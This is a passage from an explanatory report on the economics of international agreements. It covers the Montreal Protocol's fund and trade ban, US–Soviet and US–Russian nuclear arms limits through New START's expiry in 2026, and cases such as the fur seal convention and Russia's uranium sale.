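The 1974 hypothesis predicted a slow, worldwide decline in ozone, and forecasts of its size kept changing. The ozone hole, which the models had not predicted, showed that ozone was already disappearing. The British scientists blamed CFCs but had no proof. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one. A picture of a hole in the sky also drew far more public attention than a declining trend had.

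The US Senate approved the treaty on 14 March 1988, one day before the date on the panel's report about the northern hemisphere. Firm confirmation from the UN came later, when UNEP (1989) concluded that the evidence "strongly indicates" that chlorine and bromine chemicals were mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone losses.

But governments made their most expensive commitments after the evidence had become much stronger. In 1987, when the cause of the ozone loss was still in doubt, they agreed only to halve CFC production. In 1990 they agreed to end it. The protocol is a good example of governments acting under uncertainty, but it does not show that the evidence they had in 1987 would have persuaded them to accept a complete ban.

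### Paying poorer countries

India and China refused to join on the 1987 terms. Richer countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs, and developing countries argued that they had not created the problem and should not have to pay to fix it. The treaty gave developing countries a ten-year grace period and promised to "facilitate" aid and access to technology, but it did not specify an amount or create a fund.

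A refusal by India and China could have undone much of what other countries achieved. The two had about two billion people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. If their use of CFCs had risen to 0.3 kilograms per person a year, the treaty's ceiling for developing countries, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in 1986.

In London in June 1990, richer countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to switch away from the controlled chemicals. Andersen and colleagues credit the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, among others, for the agreement. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if more developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which in practice meant India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

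The amended treaty also says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving money and technology. If the help falls short, a government can report this, and the other parties must consider its case before taking any action against it for non-compliance. This gave poorer countries some protection if donors did not provide the money they had promised.

Poorer countries got less of what they wanted on technology. Their small CFC makers stood to lose business to the few large companies that could make the new chemicals. Richer countries promised to help with access to the technology but refused to make those companies license their patents. DuPont and its rivals therefore kept control of the more valuable market for the new chemicals, while governments paid for poorer customers to switch to them.

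The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching compared with carrying on as before. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1.2 million to convert its production line, but would have spent $300,000 of that anyway to replace a worn-out machine. The new gas costs $150,000 more over the period the fund covers, and other changes save $50,000. The incremental cost, in thousands of dollars, is 1,200 − 300 + 150 − 50 = 1,000, so the factory can ask for $1 million.

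In the acceptance test, full payment would cancel a country's adjustment costs and the extra cost of the substitute, leaving it with the benefit of a healthier ozone layer. In practice, the rules exclude some costs, and the fund can reject or reduce a claim because it covers only "agreed" costs.

This side payment was very cheap for the donors. The EPA's figures imply that foreign participation was worth about $2,200 billion to the United States. The US share of the first budget was roughly $60 million. Much of the benefit came from cuts in Europe and Japan, but even a tiny part would have covered the American contribution many times over.

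The Multilateral Fund became permanent in the 1990s and now also pays for cuts in HCFCs and HFCs. Donors have pledged more than $5 billion since 1991. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, which the fund describes as a record. For 2027 to 2029, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Of that, $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

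The protocol's expert panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for those three years, allAfrica reported during the talks. The agreed budget is a little over half the lower figure. The Secretariat calls it adequate, and the large amount left over suggests that the fund had trouble spending the money it had. But HFC cuts for most developing countries begin in 2029, so a shortage of money could soon become a reason, or an excuse, for missing them.

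### The ban on trade with outsiders

The protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Starting in 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members, and rules tightened in London barred exports of those gases to non-members from 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Under the treaty, the ban could later be extended to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but in 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible.

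A country outside the treaty could therefore lose both its supply of CFCs and its customers for products that contained them. This loss grew as more countries joined, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. For example, a country that exports $100 million of refrigerators a year would lose $10 million in sales by staying out if treaty members buy a tenth of them, and $90 million if members buy nine-tenths. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it fully complied with the limits, so the penalty fell on countries that kept using CFCs freely.

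The trade ban also protected companies inside the treaty. Without it, a producer could have moved its CFC factory to a non-member country and shipped the gas back. Dugoua thinks the ban made the limits credible enough for companies to invest in substitutes. Andersen and colleagues point out that the ban had extra force in developing countries because multinational companies based in member states owned many of the factories there that used these gases. Many of those factories also exported goods to richer countries.

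Unlike a side payment, which rewards countries for joining, a trade ban penalizes them for staying out. Once the treaty had enough members, a small country had to either join or lose access to most of the market. For a country that imported its CFCs, this was probably a strong reason to join even without much money from the fund.

India and China were less vulnerable because they made their own CFCs and had huge markets at home. They stayed out even after the treaty included trade rules, and joined only after the parties added the fund in London, which suggests that the money mattered more to them. In 2009 the protocol became the first treaty that every country in the United Nations had ratified.

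## What did ceilings on nuclear missiles cost, and what did they save?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces for most of the period from 1972 to February 2026. The early ceilings on missiles were close to what each side already had or planned, so they cost little and saved little. The limit on missile defence changed plans much more. Later treaties required deep cuts, although the end of the Cold War would probably have brought many of those anyway. Under the last treaty, New START, the United States may have saved anywhere from nothing to more than $400 billion, depending on how large a force it would otherwise have built.

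Negotiators counted different things at different times. A launcher is the equipment that fires a missile, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. A delivery vehicle is the missile or heavy bomber that carries a warhead to its target. A multiple-warhead missile carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target, so a limit on launchers or delivery vehicles does not limit the number of warheads.

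| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers frozen, at different totals for each side | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, then one | United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 delivery vehicles each, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified, but largely observed until 1986 |
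| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles each | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

(Two other treaties mattered less. START II never came into force, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a loose range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads.)

### The 1972 freeze

SALT I left the Soviet Union with 38 percent more missile launchers than the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the frozen totals for land-based missiles as 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every one it added. The overall totals therefore stayed at 1,054 + 656 = 1,710 for the United States and 1,618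 + 740 = 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

American negotiators accepted the unequal totals because the freeze left out bombers, of which the United States had at least three times as many as the Soviet Union, and because American missiles and bombers together carried more than twice as many warheads. Many senators still disliked the totals, and at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers.

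*Special SALT BriefNotes* argues that the freeze on submarines constrained only the Soviet side. The United States had no new missile submarine ready to build, and even a rushed programme could not have delivered one before 1978 or 1979. Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine a year, which could have given the Soviet Union 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, but the treaty allowed 62. If the yards had kept up that pace, the Soviet Union gave up about 20 submarines. But this estimate is based on what the yards could build, and nobody in Washington knew how many submarines Moscow meant to order. The launchers the Soviet Union dismantled in exchange for new submarine tubes were old ones it would have retired soon anyway.

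The freeze also let both sides put better missiles in existing silos, as long as the silos stayed within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The two sides then competed to improve the missiles in those silos.

### More warheads on the same missiles

In the 1970s the United States replaced 550 single-warhead land missiles with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each, and fitted 496 submarine tubes with Poseidon missiles, which usually carried about ten each.

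| American missiles | Launchers | Separate targets before | Separate targets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| All others | 664 | 664 | 664 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The same number of launchers could now hit more than four times as many targets. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with larger missiles. By the mid-1980s it had 818 land-based multiple-warhead missiles, which could carry a total of about 5,800 warheads.

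Counts of all long-range warheads, including those on bombers, show the same growth. By official American estimates, the United States had about 5,700 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500 in 1972, and they had about 9,200 and 5,000 in 1979. In 1990, the two governments declared 10,563 and 10,271 when they exchanged figures for START I. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers in both 1972 and 1990, but it had four times as many warheads in 1990 as in 1972.

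The shift to multiple warheads is the clearest case of displacement in any of these treaties, but SALT I did not start it. The United States first tested multiple-warhead missiles in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, partly to get past Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty then limited those defences, which removed most of that reason, but the deployments continued. A ban on multiple warheads in 1972 would have been more useful than the freeze on launchers, but the United States was several years ahead and didn't want to give up its lead, and the Soviet Union didn't want to be stuck behind.

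The extra warheads also made both countries less safe. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy silo, so an attacker uses at least one missile for each missile it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union's 308 heaviest missiles could in theory have aimed almost three warheads at every American silo. American officials spent much of the next decade and a great deal of money looking for ways to protect their land-based missiles.

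### The missile-defence site that Congress closed

A missile-defence system uses interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, the ABM Treaty originally limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect missile silos.

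The limit changed American plans. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had proposed up to twelve sites, under the name Safeguard, and by 1972 builders had begun a second one in Montana. The United States abandoned the Montana site early in construction. The Grand Forks site opened in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it one day later. The army shut most of it down within months.

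Safeguard had by then cost nearly $6 billion. Not all of this should be attributed to the treaty, because most of the money was already spent when Nixon signed, and the treaty allowed the United States to keep the Grand Forks site running. Congress closed the site because its 100 interceptors could do very little against thousands of Soviet warheads. That mismatch was partly due to the treaty, which kept the site small, and partly due to the Soviet decision to put more warheads on each missile.

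The treaty saved the United States the cost of ten or more sites that it never built. Nixon first estimated that the whole system would cost $6 billion to $7 billion, but the programme spent nearly that much to finish one site. Much of the money went on development, which the army would not have had to repeat, but a full system would still very likely have cost tens of billions. Congress might never have paid for it, since the Senate came within one vote of blocking even the first stage in August 1969. The saving is therefore between a few billion dollars and a few tens of billions, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

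The treaty may have saved more money indirectly, because every interceptor gives the other side a reason to add a warhead. But the two countries added thousands of warheads even with almost no defences to beat, so it is hard to say how many more they would have added if they had faced larger defences.

### Equal ceilings, then cuts

The SALT II talks gave Congress the equal numbers it had asked for. In Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to a set of treaty documents from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The final treaty lowered the limit on delivery vehicles to 2,250. It also capped the warheads on each type of missile, which closed part of the gap that SALT I had left. The Senate never approved the treaty, mainly because the Soviet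 Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Both governments still kept to its main limits for several years, and the United States scrapped some older submarines as new ones entered service.

The table below compares each limit with what the two governments declared they had around the time they signed the treaty or it took effect.

| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Limit |
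|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, delivery vehicles, 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,250 |
| START I, delivery vehicles, 1990 | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| START I, warheads, 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| New START, deployed delivery vehicles, 2011 | 882 | 521 | 700 |
| New START, deployed warheads, 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,550 |

SALT II required very little of the United States, which could have met its limit on missiles and bombers by scrapping a few dozen bombers already in storage. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 missiles or bombers, many of them old. The treaty also limited land-based missiles with multiple warheads to 820, and the Soviet Union stopped at 818. The declarations don't show whether the limit kept it from building more or whether its negotiators had asked for a number that fitted the programme they already had.

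START I was the first of these treaties to require large cuts, more than 40 percent of each side's declared warheads. But the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it. Russia could not have afforded to maintain the old force, and the United States had much less reason to keep its own. Both were below the limits by the end of 2001, Russia by about 500 warheads. START I probably made the cuts faster and easier to check, and American money paid for part of the dismantling, but the treaty caused only some of the reduction.

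At first, New START required only the United States to make cuts. Russia was already under both ceilings when the treaty took effect and could have added 179 deployed delivery vehicles within the limit. The United States had to remove 182, which it did partly by closing four launch tubes on each missile submarine. By September 2022 Russia's declared total had risen to 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so by then the treaty may have been constraining Russia too.

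New START set no limit on shorter-range nuclear weapons, and critics expected Russia to shift its effort to them. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,800 of these warheads. American estimates have fallen from 2,000 to 4,000 a decade and a half ago to 1,000 to 2,000 now, so they do not show the growth critics feared. Russia did, however, develop some new types of long-range weapon that the treaty did not cover.

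### What a larger force would cost

The best estimate of what a missile treaty saves comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020). The report projects what the Defense Department would pay if New START expired and the United States built back up to the levels in earlier treaties. For each level, it compares a cheap method, putting more warheads on each missile, with a more flexible one, buying more missiles, submarines and bombers.

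| Force level | Method | One-time cost, billions of 2020 dollars | Added cost per year, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty (1,700–2,200 warheads) | Keep current plans | 0 | 0 |
| START II (3,000–3,500) | More warheads per missile | 0.1 | 0 |
| START II (3,000–3,500) | More delivery vehicles | 114–172 | 3–8 |
| START I (6,000) | More warheads per missile, some new delivery vehicles | 88–149 | 4–10 |
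| START I (6,000) | More delivery vehicles | 410–439 | 24–28 |

The first row is zero because American forces were already within the range under the Moscow Treaty's method, which counted the weapons assigned to bombers. New START counted each bomber as one warhead.

The most expensive option would nearly triple the $240 billion the department already planned to spend on producing new delivery vehicles. Running the larger force for thirty years would add another $720 billion to $840 billion. These figures leave out new bases, new factories and any new warheads, which the Energy Department pays for, so the true costs would be higher.

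The second row matters most for judging the treaty. The United States could add around a thousand warheads for $100 million, or roughly $100,000 each, because it has warheads in storage and spare room on its missiles. New START therefore saved almost nothing on the first thousand warheads, whereas a battleship treaty saved money on the first ship that a navy did not build. New START would have saved hundreds of billions of dollars only if the United States had wanted thousands more warheads and new missiles to carry them, which no administration had planned in 2020. The budget saving up to then was probably close to zero, though the treaty gave some protection against a much more expensive race later. The Congressional Budget Office expected most of the extra spending to come decades after a decision to expand, since new delivery vehicles would not be ready before the late 2030s.

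The talks also added to military spending. Governments often kept programmes going so that they would have something to trade, and Nixon's officials defended Safeguard to Congress on those grounds. After SALT I, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could not support the agreement unless Congress funded the new Trident submarine and a new bomber. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, backed a long-range cruise missile partly as something to give up in later talks. The armed services came to value it, and the United States never traded it away. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan used the same argument for the MX, a ten-warhead missile, and deployed 50.

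Some of these programmes would have gone ahead without any talks. The Trident submarine, for example, replaced boats that were wearing out. But when a government buys a weapon to gain leverage in the talks and then keeps it, the spending reduces what the treaty saved. No reliable total exists for this spending, but for SALT I it could easily have exceeded any saving on launchers.

### Why both governments accepted the limits

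The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In 1963 they agreed on a direct telegraph line and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they did not agree to limit missiles. When President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze in January 1964, the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused to make that lead permanent. It spent the rest of the decade catching up.

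By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, and each side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other's cities. Another hundred launchers would not have changed that, so they were worth much less than in 1962. The ABM Treaty made this situation more durable by preventing either side from building a nationwide missile defense. Rough parity also meant that a freeze no longer locked in a clear lead for one side, although both sides kept adding warheads, which suggests that neither government thought the competition was over.

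Satellites let each country check the limits without inspectors. Both had been photographing each other from orbit since the early 1960s. A silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, so analysts could count silos with some confidence. Under SALT I, each government promised not to interfere with the other's checks (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022). Missiles on trucks were harder to count. The treaty did not ban them, but the American delegation declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the treaty's aims, because the United States could not verify their number.

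Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. This helps explain why SALT I limited launchers, and why the arms race continued in warheads. SALT II counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if the country had tested that type with them. Only START I and New START let inspectors check the missiles themselves. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 visits a year, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

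Both governments also faced budget pressure. The United States was paying for the war in Vietnam, and Congress had become hostile to new weapons. The Soviet Union was spending a much larger share of a smaller economy on its forces. But this pressure seems to have influenced what each government was willing to build more than what it was willing to sign, since both kept spending on everything the agreement did not limit.

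In terms of the acceptance test, SALT I gave each side a small saving and some reduction in threat. Each side gave up almost nothing in return, and satellites kept the expected loss from cheating low, so neither needed to be paid to accept the deal. Stricter limits on warheads became possible only with inspections and a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending.

### After New START

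Russia stopped exchanging data under New START in 2023, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. American officials could no longer confirm that it did. The State Department judged that Russia had made no large increase in 2024 but may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the department based that judgement on American intelligence gathered from a distance, without inspections.

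In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no inspections. The White House press secretary called it "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, and President Donald Trump also sounded favourable, but Washington gave no formal answer before the deadline.

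On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, Trump wrote that the United States would seek a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The next day a senior State Department official confirmed to the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva that the central limits had lapsed (DiNanno (2026), *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). Another official, Christopher Yeaw, rejected Russia's offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Reports at the time described an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, but neither president had approved it.

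On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within New START's limits only as long as the United States did. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* adds that he saw no sign that the United States was in a hurry to exceed them. Some analysts told Reuters that Russia wanted to avoid the cost of an arms race while the war in Ukraine strained its budget (Trevelyan and Teterevleva (2026), in *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty*).

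No replacement treaty is in sight. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses for much the same reason that the Soviet Union refused in 1964. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

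There is no clear public evidence that either side has added warheads to its deployed forces since February. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads, up from 1,718 in Federation of American Scientists (2025). Their total includes about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, which New START did not count, so it does not show that Russia has exceeded the treaty's old limit of 1,550. They estimate that Russia has 1,596 warheads on missiles alone, slightly over that limit, but still think it is probably below it. Outside estimates are not precise enough to settle a difference of about 50 warheads, and they will become less reliable the longer the two governments exchange no data.

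Both countries could add warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the room for growth as follows:

| Possible additions | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |

Crews could load bombers within days or weeks. Submarines would take months, because each has to return to port, and land-based missiles could take years.

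The United States has kept that option open. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the closed submarine tubes after 1 March 2026. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review now under way may reduce the demand for a larger force by giving less weight to plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. In late October Balzer, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was still urging the administration to add warheads (*A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, 2026), which suggests that it had not yet done so on a large scale. Putin's offer covered only one year, and Russia will consider in 2027 whether to keep to the limits any longer.

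## When else have states been paid to stop producing?

States have sometimes paid others to give something up, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted missile ceilings without payment. Through the Multilateral Fund, donors paid other states to give up CFCs. Canada and Japan stopped hunting fur seals at sea in return for a share of the skins taken on land. Russia closed its last plutonium reactors and sold much of its weapons uranium. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 also accepted limits in return for benefits, but both deals collapsed within about eight years.

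| Deal | What stopped | Payment | Did it arrive? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Seal hunting at sea | A fixed share of skins taken on land | Yes | Japan withdrew in 1940 |
| Uranium purchase, 1993 | Storage of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium | About $17 billion | Yes, with one long break | Completed in 2013 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea's plutonium production | Fuel oil and two power reactors | Oil mostly, reactors never | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
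| Plutonium reactors, 2003 | Russia's last three | Two coal-fired plants | Yes, years late | Reactors closed in 2008 and 2010 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Most uranium enrichment | Relief from sanctions | For about two years | United States left in 2018 |

### Seal skins for not hunting

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. In 1911 the United States owned the most important breeding grounds, the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, and Russia and Japan had smaller ones. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals from ships. The United States had seized some Canadian ships in the 1880s, but an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no exclusive rights in the Bering Sea. Canada and Japan therefore had a legal right to hunt, which they could give up in exchange for payment.

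Hunting at sea wasted seals. Crews could not easily tell females from young males, many dead seals sank before anyone could reach them, and pups on shore starved if their mothers died. On the islands, hunters could pick out young males, and because one bull mates with dozens of females, killing most of the young males hardly reduces births. Ending the hunt at sea would let the herd recover and support a much larger catch on land.

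The effect is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose Canadian and Japanese crews each bring home 5,000 skins a year, and their voyages cost 40 percent of what the skins sell for. Each country's profit is then worth 3,000 skins. The United States takes 10,000 skins on land from a shrinking herd. After a ban at sea, the land catch rises to L skins, of which Canada and Japan receive 15 percent each and the United States keeps the rest. Canada and Japan gain if

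0.15 × L > 3,000, so L must exceed 20,000.

The United States gains if its 70% share of the land catch exceeds 10,000 skins, which requires a catch of only about 14,300. If the land catch reaches 40,000, Canada and Japan get 6,000 skins each, twice their old profit, and the United States keeps 28,000. The extra skins that the ban makes possible cover the payments to Canada and Japan.

Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of their skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Japan gave 10 percent of its own island catch to each of the other three. The American herd was too depleted in 1911 to yield many skins, so the United States advanced $200,000 each to Britain (for Canada) and Japan and recovered the money later in skins. If the United States stopped all killing to let the herd grow,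 it owed each of them $10,000 a year. Congress banned commercial killing for five years from 1912.

The negotiators also planned for cheating. Russia and Japan could have avoided sharing by never harvesting, so in the last ten years of the term they had to kill at least 5 percent of their herds each year, within limits that protected the young males. If the American herd fell below 100,000, the United States could stop killing and pay nothing, so Canada and Japan had a direct interest in the herd's survival. Members closed their ports to sealing ships and refused to import uncertified skins. Any member's navy could seize an offending ship, but only the ship's home country could try the crew.

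The arrangement lasted almost thirty years, past its original fifteen-year term, and the American herd grew from a few hundred thousand seals to more than a million. UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911) dates Japan's withdrawal to 23 October 1940, and the treaty required a year's notice. Japan complained that the seals were eating too many valuable fish. It still received the same share of the skins, but that share did not make up for the fish lost to the growing herd. In 1957 the four countries restored the ban in the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, again with shares for Canada and Japan.

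### Heat for two Siberian cities

By 1992 Russia had shut ten of its thirteen plutonium production reactors, which make material for nuclear weapons. The Defence Ministry soon stopped buying plutonium from the other three, according to The Moscow Times, but Russia kept them running because they also supplied heat and electricity to the cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) reports that two reactors met about 70 percent of Seversk's needs, while the third provided 60 percent of Zheleznogorsk's heat and 98 percent of its electricity. Nearly 300,000 people depended on the reactors, in a region where winter temperatures can drop to −40 degrees. Russia therefore still needed the reactors for civilian heating after their plutonium had lost most of its value in competing with rival states.

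The reactors went on making up to 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons. In 1994 the American vice president, Al Gore, and Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed an agreement to close them by 2000. It never took effect, because the two governments could not agree on who would pay to replace the heat the reactors supplied. In 1997 they tried a cheaper idea, altering the reactor cores to produce heat without weapons-grade plutonium. The United States spent about $42.5 million studying this before giving up.

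In March 2003 the United States agreed to pay to upgrade a coal-fired plant at Seversk and build a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would shut the reactors as soon as the plants could supply enough heat and power. The agreement set a deadline of 2006, but by 2004 the US Department of Energy planned to finish the plants in 2008 and 2011. Seventeen organisations helped manage the work, and a dispute over the value of a building site took nine months to settle. The estimated cost rose from $466 million to as much as $1 billion.

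GAO warned that Russia had little reason to control costs while the United States was paying the whole bill, and recommended asking Russia to contribute. The State Department disagreed, because a Russian shortfall could delay the plants and keep the reactors running. The State Department was probably right, since the United States' priority was closing the reactors. But even with the United States paying for everything, Russia did not cooperate fully. It refused to run the reactors less in the meantime, although doing so could have cut plutonium output by up to a quarter, and it turned down $21 million of safety improvements after a dispute over American workers' access to the sites.

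GAO later reported that Russia cut both reactors at Seversk to half power after the first new boiler and turbine started up there in December 2007. Russia closed them in April and June 2008, more than six months before the revised deadline. It closed the Zheleznogorsk reactor on 15 April 2010, when the new plant was about a year from completion. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010) gives that date as the end of Russian production of weapons-grade material.

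Bunnell (2008), in *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed*, puts the American contribution at $926 million, while Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* gives $728 million. Britain, Canada and others also donated. The reactors kept making plutonium during the argument over who would pay. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a research project, estimates that the three reactors had made about 18 tonnes since 1994. By GAO's conversion, that is enough for 4,500 weapons, and more than half of it was made after the original deadline of 2000. Russia had promised not to use this plutonium in weapons, and from 1997 American monitors checked that it stayed in storage.

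### Buying weapons uranium as fuel

Russia also had far more weapons uranium than it needed. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that releases energy in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to 4 or 5 percent for power plants and to around 90 percent for weapons. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested diluting Soviet weapons uranium and selling it to American power companies as fuel.

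The two governments signed a deal in February 1993. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, in *Looking Back*, both former Russian officials, describe how Russian plants mixed 500 tonnes of weapons uranium with uranium at about 1.5 percent, to make 15,200 tonnes of fuel. If the weapons uranium was 90 percent pure, the mixture works out at

(500 × 0.90 + 14,700 × 0.015) ÷ 15,200 ≈ 4.4 percent,

which is right for a power plant and useless for a bomb. Russia did the diluting at home, which kept its nuclear workers employed and its secrets safe. American inspectors measured the flow and enrichment of the uranium in three pipes, two leading into the mixing point and one leading out.

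The United States paid as the fuel arrived. This worked until Congress privatised the American buyer, USEC, in 1996 and restricted sales of natural uranium in the United States. The price of each shipment covered the natural uranium it replaced and the work of enriching it, and USEC could no longer pay for the natural uranium. Deliveries stopped for more than six months, and the deal nearly collapsed. In March 1999 the governments agreed that Russia could take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium or sell it to a group of Western companies. Deliveries resumed that August.

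Nationalists in the Russian parliament said the price was robbery, but parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw. Russia had another 700 tonnes of weapons uranium, by one Western estimate, so the sale hardly weakened it. It also badly needed the money, which made up almost 3 percent of federal revenue in 1999. The last shipment left for the United States in late 2013. For two decades, uranium from Russian warheads had supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear plants.

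Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue at up to $17 billion, and the American energy secretary gave about the same figure, according to The Moscow Times (2013). Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) describes an $8 billion programme. The lower figure probably covers only USEC's payments, not the natural uranium that Russia sold separately. At $17 billion, the price was about $850,000 for each of the 20,000 warheads the uranium could have made, and American power companies got fuel they would have had to buy anyway.

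### North Korea's freeze

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. It would stop running a small reactor at Yongbyon, stop building two larger ones, and leave about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage under international inspection. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation, KEDO, to deliver both.

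The oil and reactors offered to North Korea were in effect payment for giving up a possible route to nuclear weapons, although the two governments presented the oil as a replacement for lost energy. The reactor that North Korea switched off had a capacity of only 5 megawatts, and the two unfinished ones would have added 250. The promised reactors would supply about 2,000 megawatts, roughly eight times as much as North Korea was giving up, and its grid could not have carried that power without expensive upgrades.

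GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that 1.9 million tonnes of oil had arrived by July 1999, out of about 2 million due by then. It also notes reports that North Korea had resold some of the oil abroad. According to a fact sheet published by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), other countries were expected to pay for most of the oil and the United States about $5 million. Instead, KEDO had to borrow for more than a third of its early purchases, according to the Arms Control Association, and its $47 million debt was discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing. American payments to KEDO rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). *Congress' Role in U.S. Assistance to North Korea* (2025) puts the total at $403.7 million.

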